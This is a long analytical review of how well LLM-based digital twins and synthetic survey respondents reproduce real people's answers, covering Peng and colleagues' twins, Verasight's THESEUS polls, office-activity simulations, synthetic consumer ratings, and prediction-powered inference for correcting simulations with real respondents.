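$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |t_i - h_i|}{\text{range of the scale}}.$$

The fraction contains the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between a twin's answers and the person's. A twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answers 5 scores $1 - 1/6$, or 0.833. This measure is generous, since a random answer on the same scale scores 0.71 on average when the person's answer is 4, and still averages 0.50 when it is 7.

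The second measure is the correlation between $t_i$ and $h_i$ across people, calculated separately for each outcome. It is high when people who give higher answers than others have twins who do the same, even if every twin's answer is two points too high. Park and colleagues' 2024 study reported much higher correlations, but Peng and colleagues point out that it calculated them across questions for each person. A twin that gave everyone's average answer to each question could score well on that measure without distinguishing one person from another.

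| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The nearest human benchmark for accuracy is the 0.817 from the Twin-2K-500 retest, though that came from different questions. The full profile's advantage over demographics, 0.002, was not statistically significant. Its advantage over an empty profile was significant but only 0.014. Nearly all of the improvement over random answers came from the model's general idea of how people respond. (The empty profile's correlation is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

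The full profile improved the correlation, but only to a low 0.197. Squaring that gives about 4% of the variation in people's answers, which is within the range Hu and Collier found for simple profiles on other tasks. Correlations were lower for political questions and for questions where one answer was more socially acceptable. Changing the model made little difference. GPT-4.1's best correlation was 0.232, and neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro exceeded it.

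### Why accuracy and correlation part

Correlation and accuracy can diverge widely, as they did for Lack of Control, an outcome in which people rated how little control they felt they had. The correlation between twins and people rose from 0.105 with demographics only to 0.555 with the full profile, one of the clearest successes for individual detail. Yet accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

Peng and colleagues give an example of how full profiles can improve the ordering of people without reducing the error in each answer. Two people with similar demographics rate themselves 2 and 4. Digital twins given only demographics might both answer 3, while twins given full profiles might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but only the twins with full profiles rank the two people correctly.

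The squared-error formula for simulated groups also applies to individuals, and it shows why accuracy is so hard to improve. If twins and people have the same average answer, the error is $\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_h^2 - 2r\,\sigma_t\sigma_h$, where $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_h$ are the spreads of their answers and $r$ is the correlation. For a given $r$, the lowest possible error is $(1 - r^2)\,\sigma_h^2$, while predicting the average answer for everyone gives an error of $\sigma_h^2$. At $r = 0.197$, twins therefore reduce the error by at most 4%.

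The average error for Lack of Control fell 14%, from 0.108 to 0.093, which is a larger gain than it looks. Even an ideal forecast with a correlation of 0.555 has a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of $\sqrt{1 - 0.555^2}$, or 83%, of the spread in people's answers. So a profile can be quite informative about who feels less in control than others and still leave most of the error.

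The twins' answers were less spread out than the people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, which Peng and colleagues treat as a failure to make twins individual enough. But the same formula gives the smallest error when $\sigma_t = r\,\sigma_h$, so twins meant to predict individuals should have only about a fifth of the human spread when the correlation is 0.197. If they had the full human spread, their squared error would be 61% higher than if they all gave the average answer. A simulated population, however, needs a realistic spread, so twins can't do both jobs well unless the correlation is high.

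### Five distortions

The study's current title comes from five ways in which the twins distorted people.

The first is insufficient individuation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of twins given full profiles differed by an average of 0.252 from those of the people they represented, but by only 0.175 from those of a model given an empty profile. The evidence for the second, stereotyping, is that the full-profile twins' answers were even closer to those of twins given only demographics, with a distance of 0.132.

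These distances are weaker evidence than they seem. Measured by typical error, an ideal forecast is $r\,\sigma_h$ from the average answer and $\sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sigma_h$ from the person's answer, so it is closer to the average unless $r$ exceeds 0.71. A twin could fail the test because the model ignores most of the profile, or because the profile is barely relevant to the question.

Peng and colleagues separate these causes better by training XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, on the same profiles. Unlike a twin, XGBoost needs some people to answer the new question first. Even after it learned from 650 people, its correlation with the remaining people's answers stayed below 0.29, and the full profile made it only slightly more accurate than demographics did. These results suggest that much of the twins' weakness comes from the profiles, which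 contain little about how someone will react to an unfamiliar hiring algorithm, although more training data might improve XGBoost's results. The twins matched the correlation that XGBoost reached after learning from about 180 people, which is impressive because they had seen no answers to the question.

The other three distortions are harder to blame on the profiles:

- Representation bias: twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
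- Ideological bias: twins thought better of other people than the real participants did, and also of technology. For example, they were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found targeted advertising less intrusive.
- Hyper-rationality: twins tended to display perfect knowledge and to choose the textbook-rational answer.

The last pattern changed when the experiment was famous. People tend to stay with whatever option is preselected, and the twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic test of it but not in a new one, probably because they had learned the published result in training. A researcher who tests twins only on well-known experiments would therefore overestimate how well they imitate human irrationality.

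Experience with people doesn't seem to help anticipate such errors. Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mainly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments. The actual effect on people fell within the margin of error of the experts' predictions in all five experiments, but the effect on twins fell outside it in three.

### When more detail does help

In the Columbia study, a full profile barely improved accuracy over demographics alone, while in Park and colleagues' rewritten study it added 12 points. The newer model and the scoring may each account for some of the difference. Park and colleagues counted exact matches, whereas a measure based on distance gives partial credit to safe answers near the middle. The most likely reason is that their profiles were more closely related to the questions. An interview about someone's life has much more in common with a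 survey about the same person's work, religion and opinions than with a test of reactions to new products and scenarios.

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from Germany's Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey that has run since 1984. They set aside 183 questions at random and built the profiles from basic demographics and up to 728 other questions. With one model, Qwen 3, the correlation across people rose from 0.299 with demographics alone to 0.590 with the full profile, and accuracy rose from 0.717 to 0.767. In a separate test, the full profile raised accuracy by 10.8 points over an empty one, compared with 1.4 points in the Columbia study.

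Because the questions were split at random, the profile and the test cover the same subjects. Questions about migration and integration make up 19% of the profile and 22% of the test. Kinzinger and Hartmann removed near-duplicates, but answers about when and why someone came to Germany could still help predict many others. Their models and country also differ from the Columbia study's, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of subject matter, but it does show that weak correlations aren't inevitable. A company with years of survey data on its customers could reasonably expect a twin to fill in a missing answer of a familiar kind, but not to predict reactions to something new.

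The amount of information mattered more than which questions it came from. Randomly chosen questions worked as well as the ones on which people differ most, which Kinzinger and Hartmann had expected to be the most useful. The last quarter of the questions added little.

In Park and colleagues' work, richer profiles also reduced many of the distortions. Twins given only demographics matched the answers of a model without a persona 75% of the time, but those of the person they represented only 61% of the time. For twins given interviews and survey answers, these figures were 64% and 73%. The spread of answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human spread. In five experiments, twins with only demographics exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, compared with 4.9 for the richer twins. A study whose sample size was based on these exaggerated effects would have far too few participants.

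Adding interviews and surveys didn't make the twins less hyper-rational. The participants had also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' choices were off by 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people who repeated the games differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. A two-hour interview about someone's life evidently did little to help the model predict what that person would do with money. Park and colleagues suggest that people may express their values sincerely in an interview and still act differently when money or reputation is involved.

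### A day at the office

Recording what people do might therefore help more than asking them about themselves. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from *CoMPosT*'s) tested this in a shared office. The researchers recorded one working week with eleven cameras and labelled everyone's activity as one of six kinds, such as using a computer, talking, eating or being out of the room. They then simulated the five people who were there most in a virtual copy of the office, for eight hours at a time.

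All the agents had the same memory and planning software, but they received different information:

- no persona, only a name and pronouns;
- an authored persona, in which the real person described their own role, relationships and habits;
- an inferred persona, in which the habits came from the recordings instead;
- a persona with two recorded days as examples;
- a persona with statistics from the person's own records, which chose the next activity in place of the language model;
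- an inferred persona with both the statistics and the language model proposing activities.

The table shows averages over three language models. The first column measures how much the simulated division of time among activities differed from the real one, where 0 is a perfect match. The second compares how often the agent changed activity each day with the real average of 26.7. The third measures how much one person's days differed from each other, which was 0.097 for the real people.

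| Information | Error in time use | Changes of activity | Variation between days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.21 | 13.0 too few | 0.058 |
| Authored persona | 0.24 | 10.8 too few | 0.043 |
| Inferred persona | 0.19 | 15.0 too few | 0.064 |
| Two example days | 0.22 | 13.4 too few | 0.044 |
| Statistics | 0.010 | 38.0 too many | 0.018 |
| Statistics and language model | 0.010 | 32.3 too many | 0.026 |

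People's descriptions of their own habits didn't reliably make the simulated days more like their real ones. The authored persona did better than no persona on some measures and worse on others. The inferred persona was more consistent. Across 13 measures of how activities were distributed and ordered, it came closer to the real data in 38 of 39 comparisons with the other three methods that used no statistics. But only 13 of those differences were clearly different from zero, and all were small compared with the effect of using statistics.

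The statistics came from the same days that the simulation had to match, so a close fit in time use was almost guaranteed. The remaining columns are more informative. Agents given the statistics changed activity more than twice as often as the real people, and their days were nearly identical to one another. The statistics covered which activity tends to follow which and what the person does at each time of day, so the agents could reproduce a person's averages without reproducing the long stretches of work and the unusual days in the real week.

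The study covered only five people in one office, so it can't establish how useful personas are for simulating daily life. Cheng and colleagues also recorded only outward activity, so an agent could match a person's schedule perfectly without any information about why they left the room.

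## Synthetic samples in place of survey respondents

Researchers who use a synthetic sample give agents different personas, ask them all the same questions, and count the answers as they would count those of survey respondents. A pollster needs accurate totals and doesn't have to predict each person's answers correctly. Peng and colleagues' digital twins predicted individuals poorly, but a thousand such twins could still produce the right total if their errors cancelled out, which is what researchers who use synthetic samples rely on.

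The main attraction of synthetic respondents is their lower cost. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) estimates that only 0.5% to 2% of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and texts and complete an interview. Pollsters have to contact more people to make up for this. *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an article by a machine-learning researcher published by AM 920 The Answer, reports that one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people.

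### Building the sample

Morris and colleagues wrote their report for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people. After three disappointing attempts at synthetic polling, they tried to build the strongest version they could, called THESEUS. They based its agents on the records of 1,000 adult citizens from the American Community Survey, a large government survey that gives each person's age, sex, race, education, income and location. These records contain nothing about politics, so they used statistical models trained on about 15,000 Verasight interviews to give each agent a likely party, ideology, 2024 vote, news source and view of personal finances.

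The language model GPT-5.4 received each profile as the transcript of a background interview. One agent was a Black man aged 45 to 64 in South Carolina, with no education beyond high school and a household income below $25,000. He was a very liberal independent who had not voted in 2024 and got his political news from television. The model answered 16 questions as this man, giving a probability for each option. The researchers then weighted the agents, as pollsters weight real respondents, so that the sample matched census figures and the mix of political views in Verasight's surveys.

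The researchers' prompt instructed the model to give "don't know" a probability of 18% to 35% on policy details that most people haven't thought about. This was reasonable, because Verasight's first synthetic sample had produced almost no such answers to a question about housing rules. But it means the share of undecided people in the results partly reflects what the researchers assumed beforehand.

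### Why 5,000 agents are not 5,000 people

If a pollster asks $n$ randomly chosen people a yes-or-no question, and a share $p$ of the population would say yes, the poll result typically misses $p$ by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an evenly divided public, that is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 people and 0.7 with 5,000. The error shrinks as the sample grows because the pollster picks each person independently, so picking too many people who would say yes at one point tends to be offset by picking too many who would say no at another.

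Agents that run on the same model share its mistakes. If the model overestimates support for a law, it is likely to do so for most of the personas, and each new agent repeats the error. With a bias of $b$, the typical error becomes

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If the bias is 6 points, the typical error is 6.4 points with 500 agents and 6.04 with 5,000, and adding more agents can't bring it below 6. Similarly, THESEUS's average error fell from 6.8 points to 6.7 when Morris and colleagues increased the sample from 500 agents to 5,000.

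One can also calculate how many independent respondents the agents are worth. Let $r$ be the correlation, across questions, between the errors of any two agents. Then $n$ agents are worth

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent ones. Even if $r$ is only 0.01, 5,000 agents are worth 98, and a million are worth fewer than 100.

A synthetic poll can therefore look much more precise than it is. Readers who see a sample size of 5,000 will expect a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way, but an average error of 6.7 points is typical of a random sample of about 35 people. Verian, another company that surveys real people, warns of an "illusion of precision". A margin of error calculated for agents measures only how much the result would change if one drew different personas and asked the same model again.

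When Morris and colleagues combined a GPT model with a Claude model, the overall error was essentially unchanged, which suggests that the two have similar biases that do not offset each other. Giving the agents a briefing on current news made most answers worse. The agents treated the national picture in the briefing as an instruction and converged on it, so the differences between their profiles mattered less.

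### Where the totals go wrong

The Pew Research Center published its own test of the method in September 2026. Smith and colleagues created digital twins and compared their answers with the results of high-quality polls, including questions about current events and factual knowledge. They found the poor overall accuracy, large errors for Republicans and Black adults, and near-unanimous answers already described. The results also changed with the AI model, so what a synthetic poll's buyer gets depends partly on which model the provider chose. In Verasight's first experiment, described in Morris's *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, the average error ranged from 4 to 23 points depending on the model.

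Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, states that Pew doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion. Pew has a stake in the question, since its reputation rests on interviewing people, but its finding agrees with Verasight's more detailed results, which show how much the error depends on the survey question. The table gives THESEUS's average error across the answer options for eight of its 16 questions.

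| Question | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate would you vote for in the congressional election? | 1.8 |
| Do you approve of Donald Trump's performance as president? | 2.1 |
| Do you approve of the new tariffs? | 5.3 |
| Should the US adopt government health insurance for everyone? | 6.5 |
| Should Washington, DC become a state? | 8.8 |
| Would you consider a candidate from a new party? | 10.1 |
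| How should Congress balance taxes and social spending? | 11.0 |
| How much have you heard about the US strike in Venezuela? | 12.8 |

The errors on the first two questions are close to what a real poll of 1,000 people would produce. Party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95% of the variation in people's answers to those questions, and THESEUS included all three in each agent's profile. These traits are much less predictive of whether someone would consider a new party. The strike in Venezuela took place after the model's training, so the training data had no record of how much attention it received.

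The average error across all 16 questions was 6.6 points, which is probably close to the best THESEUS can do, because Morris and colleagues tried several versions on the same questions. One change, asking the model to reason through the profile before answering, cut the error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. The agents also had an advantage because their political views came from the same interviews as the correct answers. In an earlier Verasight study of 52 questions, mostly about subjects such as health care, education and technology, the average error was 14.5 points. That study used an older model and thinner profiles, so the subject matter may not explain the whole difference.

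Some of THESEUS's errors cancelled out, so the totals looked more accurate than the individual answers were. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The simulated answers for both parties were too close to an even split, whereas Pew's synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups.

The way Verasight built its agents may have contributed. Separate statistical models predicted each agent's party, ideology and past vote from demographic and geographic data. If the models predicted each trait independently of the others, some Republican agents would have received liberal views or a Democratic vote, and it would have been reasonable for GPT-5.4 to place them near the middle. Morris and colleagues attribute 3.6 points of the total error to the predicted traits and about 3.0 to the language model. This division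 is rough because the 3.6 measures how far the predicted traits were from the real figures, not how much they distorted the 16 answers.

### Elections that the model couldn't have read about

A synthetic sample can do well on a question because the result was in the model's training data, a problem called training-data contamination. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so when Argyle and colleagues had it simulate votes in the 2016 election, its training data probably included a great deal about who won and which groups had supported whom. This can happen even if the particular survey wasn't in the training data. Pollsters have published thousands of results on Trump's approval, and a model that learned the usual figure could score well without representing why people approve or disapprove of him.

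A test can rule this out only by using results that don't exist yet. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* did this for 14 competitive races. The company drew 1,000 personas for each state from a population model matched to the 2024 election results and Pew's national figures on party identification. GPT-6-sol estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. Verasight fixed the forecasts five weeks before election day and later compared them with preliminary returns and polling averages from the same date as the forecasts.

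| | Synthetic polls | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners correctly called | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, so it splits into the average lean and the remaining variation from race to race:

$$8.3^2 \approx 5.7^2 + 6.0^2, \qquad 6.4^2 \approx 3.8^2 + 5.1^2.$$

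Without the lean, the synthetic polls would have had a typical error of 6.0 points, and the polling averages 5.1 points. About two thirds of the gap in squared error therefore came from this lean, a shift in the same direction across all the states. Matching the personas to the 2024 election, which Republicans won, may have contributed to it.

Verasight has a commercial interest in synthetic polls doing badly, and it built the ones in this test. But it couldn't adjust the forecasts to fit the results, and its method was public. Fourteen races in one year are too few to establish a reliable difference of 1.9 points, especially since errors in the same election tend to run in the same direction. The test is stronger evidence against the claim that synthetic polls already beat real ones. The test was also not especially hard for the model, which could use past votes and may have had access to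 early polls of the same races.

Verasight also compared the synthetic voters with an election poll that CNN published. Groups that leaned more Democratic in the poll usually did so in the simulation too, with a correlation of 0.79, but the simulation understated the differences between groups. The largest errors were for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Past votes and party are least informative for these groups, which are also the ones a campaign would most want to poll.

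### Consistent but wrong

A company might test a synthetic sample by running it again and checking that the results agree. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a German research centre's blog, summarises a study by Jahn, Klinke and colleagues of how useful this check is. The researchers ran the same survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, each time with new human participants and with synthetic samples from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. They collected 11,648 sets of answers covering 123 variables.

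The synthetic respondents were created in three ways. The simplest was to generate a whole batch in one prompt, and the results passed 59% of the checks for consistency between waves. Generating respondents one after another raised this to 75%. The best method was to create a varied set of personas, then expand it into a larger sample. This passed 86% of the checks, nearly matching the human samples' 87%.

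The synthetic samples agreed much less well with the human ones. They averaged below 0.50 on the study's measure of alignment in nearly all conditions, and the methods that greatly improved consistency improved alignment far less. A model with a stable bias would also give consistent results. A client might take the 86% as evidence of quality, but it measures only whether the same procedure gives the same answer.

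*Synthetic replacements for human survey data* (Bisbee et al., 2024) found that the same prompt gave different results over a three-month period. A company that uses a commercial model to track opinion over a year could therefore mistake the effect of a model update for a change in public opinion.

### Do the personas improve the totals?

A model can already roughly predict how people answer without a persona, so personas are worth adding only if they bring the totals closer to the real ones. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested this on 31 questions from the World Values Survey. They described each American respondent by up to eight attributes from the survey records, including age, education, occupation, religion and income. Two models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, answered every question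 with and without the description, which produced more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs.

The personas did not clearly improve the overall match with the survey, and in many cases they made it significantly worse. Answers to most questions hardly changed. The match worsened mainly on a few questions and in groups with few members in the survey. Taday Morocho and colleagues conclude that the personas moved the error around without reducing it, so a researcher who checked only the total could miss a large new error in a small group.

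The study tested two small models, one from 2023, with one form of prompt and one answer per case. Readers may take the number 70,000 as a sign of more certainty than the study can give, because it covers only 31 questions in one country. Showing how personas perform on surveys in general would require more questions. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that success varies with how much people's answers to a question differ, and cites earlier evidence that personas help more when people largely agree.

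More detail may not help either. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, built synthetic respondents from nearly 1,000 real Americans and announced in August 2026 that richer personas had made its synthetic polls worse. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces the announcement. When Verasight added voting records and an opinion on tariffs to its profiles, some estimates improved and others got worse.

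### Ranking toothpaste

The best evidence in favour of synthetic samples comes from market research. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys in which a total of 9,300 Americans rated how likely they were to buy proposed personal care products, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The researchers, who worked at Colgate-Palmolive and the data-science firm PyMC Labs, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash the respondents' demographic details and the same product descriptions.

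When asked for a number, the models usually answered 3, while most people had answered 4 or 5. Maier and colleagues therefore let the models reply in a sentence or two and converted the text into a rating. They wrote a reference statement for each of the five ratings and turned the statements and the reply into vectors. They then gave each rating a probability in proportion to how similar its statement's vector was to the reply's. A reply such as "I like the ingredients, but it would have to be cheaper" might count partly as a 3 and partly as a 4.

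This method, semantic similarity rating, made the spread of ratings much more realistic. With GPT-4o, the similarity between the real and synthetic distributions rose from 0.26 to 0.88, measured as 1 minus the largest gap between their cumulative shares.

A company choosing which product to develop cares more about the ranking. For this, Maier and colleagues correlated the products' average synthetic ratings with their average human ratings. They also split each human panel in half 2,000 times and correlated the two halves, to find out how well one group of people predicts another. Their score is the ratio

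$$\rho = \frac{R_{\text{human, synthetic}}}{R_{\text{human, human}}},$$

which was 90% for GPT-4o. This is the source of the claim that synthetic consumers reach 90% of human reliability. It doesn't mean that the models predicted 90% of answers or purchases. According to Popular AI, the correlation between GPT-4o's averages and the human ones was 0.724, so the synthetic ratings accounted for about half of the variation between products.

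The correlation between the two halves is the highest attainable only for a forecast as noisy as half a human panel, although Maier and colleagues describe it as the highest attainable. Suppose each half-panel's average is a product's true appeal plus random noise. If the two halves correlate at $R$, a forecast that matched the true appeal exactly would correlate with either half at the higher value of $\sqrt{R}$. The published figures imply an $R$ of about 0.80, so a perfect forecast would score $\sqrt{0.80}/0.80$, or 112%. GPT-4o reached about 81% of that. This is still a good result, and better than that of a conventional machine-learning program, which was trained on half of the surveys and scored 65% on the others. The language models were given no survey answers to learn from, and the results probably weren't in their training data either, because the surveys were a company's own research.

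Personas mattered a great deal here, in a way that may explain the disappointing results on the World Values Survey. Without demographic details, Gemini's match with the real spread of ratings improved from 0.80 to 0.91, and its average rating was exactly right, but its score for ranking fell from 92% to 50%. The model rated nearly everything favorably, as the human respondents did, but its ratings reflected too little of what distinguished the products. A researcher who checked only whether the ratings looked realistic would have chosen the version without personas, which was much worse at ranking products.

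The synthetic ratings also exaggerated the differences between products. Nearly all the human averages were close to 4.0, while the models rated the less attractive products much lower than people did. The method can therefore help decide which of two products is better, but not by how much.

Its main limitation is that the researchers compared the models with what people said they would buy. They note that such ratings are biased towards positive answers, and a synthetic panel that copied people perfectly would copy that bias. Popular AI adds that Maier and colleagues adjusted their reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may work less well on new ones. It also reports a study by the Nürnberg Institute for Market Decisions in which synthetic and real consumers chose the same brand about 79% of the time. The synthetic consumers were too positive about brands and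 too similar to one another, problems that semantic similarity rating reduced but did not remove.

### Simulated experiments

Synthetic samples might work better in experiments than in polls, because an experiment measures a difference. Suppose a researcher tests whether an argument increases support for a law. If the model overestimates support by 6 points both with and without the argument, the bias disappears when the researcher subtracts one result from the other.

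Taday Morocho and colleagues cite an early study by Aher and colleagues in which language models simulated the participants in classic experiments from economics, psycholinguistics and social psychology. The simulations reproduced the direction of well-known effects.

However, the models' training data probably included descriptions of these experiments, as it apparently included descriptions of the famous test of preselected options in the case of Peng and colleagues' twins. Predicting the direction of an effect is also fairly easy, because an experiment that compares two conditions has only two possible directions, and published experiments usually confirm the researchers' hypothesis. A person who always guessed that the hypothesis was right would therefore do well on published studies without simulating the participants.

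Matching the size of an effect is harder. The bias doesn't cancel here, because models often react too strongly to the change between conditions. Even Park and colleagues' richer twins exaggerated effects by a median factor of 4.9. Too little variety among the agents can contribute, because researchers usually express an effect $d$ as the difference between conditions divided by the spread of answers. Halving the spread therefore doubles $d$, even if the difference is correct.

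Such errors can mislead a researcher who uses a simulation to plan a study with people. A simple experiment needs about $16/d^2$ people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $d$. If the true effect is 0.2, that is 400 people per group. If a simulation exaggerated the effect 4.9 times, to 0.98, the researcher would recruit only 17 per group. The experiment would then have about a 9% chance of detecting the real effect, and the researcher might abandon a treatment that works.

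### What a cheap, biased answer is good for

Many supporters of synthetic samples want to use them before a survey rather than instead of one. A researcher can give a draft questionnaire to a few hundred agents in an afternoon and look for questions that several of them misunderstand or that all of them answer alike. A mistake at this stage does little harm, because the real respondents will reveal it. The synthetic consumers in the study by Maier and colleagues explained their ratings at greater length than people did and raised specific objections to the products. A company can't tell from these comments how many customers share an objection, but it can add a survey question about it.

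The savings are smaller when a synthetic sample needs human data. Morris and colleagues estimate that the 15,000 interviews behind THESEUS would cost $65,000 to $70,000. A polling company could spread that cost over many synthetic polls, but it would have to keep paying for new interviews as opinions changed. Pollsters already publish plenty of results on the two questions on which THESEUS did best, the congressional vote and Trump's approval.

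The case for simulation is stronger when researchers can't ask people a question, either because it would distress them or because the answers needed are from the past. For example, a survey that introduced a question in 2010 has no answers to it from 1990. *AI-Augmented Surveys* fine-tuned language models on decades of survey answers to estimate missing answers like these. Researchers can check such estimates by withholding the answers from a year when the survey did ask the question and testing whether the model predicts them. However, a model could pass this test by reproducing published results for that year from its training data.

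## What would justify using simulated respondents

The evidence needed to justify a simulation depends on its use. For example, withholding one year's survey answers is a sensible way to check estimates of missing answers, but not to check a game character. The table lists the evidence needed for five uses and the role of identifiability in each.

| Use | Evidence needed | Is identifiability required? |
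|---|---|---|
| Game characters | People match behaviour to descriptions, including after long play | Yes, and it is nearly sufficient |
| Questionnaire pretesting | Real respondents answer the revised questionnaire | No, unless the aim is to find questions that confuse one group |
| Hypothesis generation | A human study tests the chosen hypotheses | Only for hypotheses about differences between kinds of people |
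| Estimates of group opinion | A sample of the group answers the same question | Not for an overall total; for differences between groups, yes, but it is not sufficient |
| Predictions about one person | That person answers held-out questions | Yes, but it is not sufficient |

If a reader can recognise real people's profiles from their answers but does no better than chance with the agents, nobody should use those agents to study how farmers differ from accountants. If the reader can't recognise the real people either, the agents haven't failed the test.

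Passing the test doesn't establish fidelity, which takes a comparison with real answers.

Pretesting a questionnaire hardly depends on personas. If it sends everyone who answers "no" to the wrong page, any agent that gives that answer will reveal the mistake. But agents don't get tired or bored, so a questionnaire that works for them may still be too long for people.

Even when a human study will follow, using a simulation to choose hypotheses can waste that study if the simulation filters them poorly. Hullman and colleagues discuss a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If a researcher had 100 ideas, ten of which would work, a simulation with those rates would approve about eight of the ten good ideas and 75 of the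 90 bad ones. About 10% of the approved ideas would work, the same as before the simulation. This calculation is pessimistic, because some of the non-significant effects may have been real ones that the original studies missed. Still, a researcher would do better to use simulations to rank ideas than to accept every idea that produces a significant simulated result.

### Why past accuracy is not enough

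The usual argument for a synthetic sample is that it matched people on earlier questions. This assumes that the model will do as well on the new question, which is often doubtful. THESEUS, for example, did much better on the congressional vote than on the strike in Venezuela.

Training-data contamination can also inflate past accuracy. *Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out an econometric framework for using such models, makes the absence of contamination a condition of valid prediction. Researchers often can't check this condition directly because developers of the largest models seldom publish their training data.

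A model can predict answers to new questions accurately and still lead to a wrong conclusion, because its remaining errors may be related to what the researcher is studying. If it slightly overestimates donations by one party's voters and underestimates the other's, its average error may be zero while its estimate of the difference is wrong. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which predictions that were 90% accurate produced an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

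A researcher can make past accuracy more informative by listing all the questions the simulation will have to answer, drawing some at random, and asking people those. The average error on this sample is a fair estimate of the average error on the whole list, but it doesn't show the error on any particular question.

### Correcting the simulation with real answers

Prediction-powered inference avoids relying on earlier questions. The researcher puts the new question to a small random sample of people and uses their answers to correct the simulation. Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer for someone with profile $x$. The researcher runs $N$ agents with profiles from the whole population. The researcher also asks $n$ real people, whose answers are $y_i$, and has the model answer for each of them from their profiles. The estimate is

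$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_j)}_{\text{simulated mean}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)}_{\text{average human-minus-simulated difference}}.$$

Suppose that 58% of 5,000 agents support a law. Among 200 real people, 49% support it, but the model predicted 56% for those same people. The model overestimated their support by 7 points, so the corrected estimate is 58 − 7, or 51%. If both sets of profiles come from the same population, the model's bias affects both sets of simulated answers equally and cancels on average, however large it is.

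But the correction adds noise of its own, since it relies on only 200 people. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes a more general version, which gives the simulation a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar{y} + \lambda\bigl(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n\bigr).$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the human average, $\bar{f}_N$ the average for all the agents, and $\bar{f}_n$ the model's average for the people in the sample. A weight of 1 gives the estimate above, and a weight of 0 leaves only the human average.

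### How many people the agents are worth

The best weight depends on $r$, the correlation across people between the model's answers and their own. With very many agents, the only remaining noise comes from the $n$ people, and the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\bigl(\sigma_y^2 - 2\lambda r\,\sigma_y\sigma_f + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2\bigr),$$

where $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the spreads of the human and simulated answers. This is smallest when $\lambda = r\sigma_y/\sigma_f$, which leaves $(1 - r^2)\,\sigma_y^2/n$. The simulation therefore multiplies the variance by $1 - r^2$, as if the researcher had asked $n/(1 - r^2)$ people.

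Peng and colleagues' digital twins had an average correlation of about 0.2 with the people they represented. At that correlation, the twins would make a sample of 200 people as precise as one of $200/0.96$, or about 208. For the question on lack of control, one of the twins' best results, the correlation was 0.555, which would make 200 people as precise as about 289. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, the margin of error would shrink from 6.9 points to 6.8 at the average correlation and to 5.8 at the higher one. Making 200 people as precise as 400 would take a correlation of 0.71.

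The weight matters a lot when the correlation is low. If simulated and human answers are equally spread out and $r$ is 0.2, a weight of 1 multiplies the variance by 1.6, so the estimate from 200 people is only as precise as one from 125 people without simulation. With the best weight, 0.2, the estimate in the example becomes 49 + 0.2 × (58 − 56), or 49.4%, which is almost the same as the 49% from the human answers alone.

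*PPI++* (2023) shows how to choose the weight from the data and proves that, in large samples, the resulting estimate is at least as precise as one from the human answers alone. But with only 20 people, the error in estimating the weight could more than cancel the 4% gain from a correlation of 0.2.

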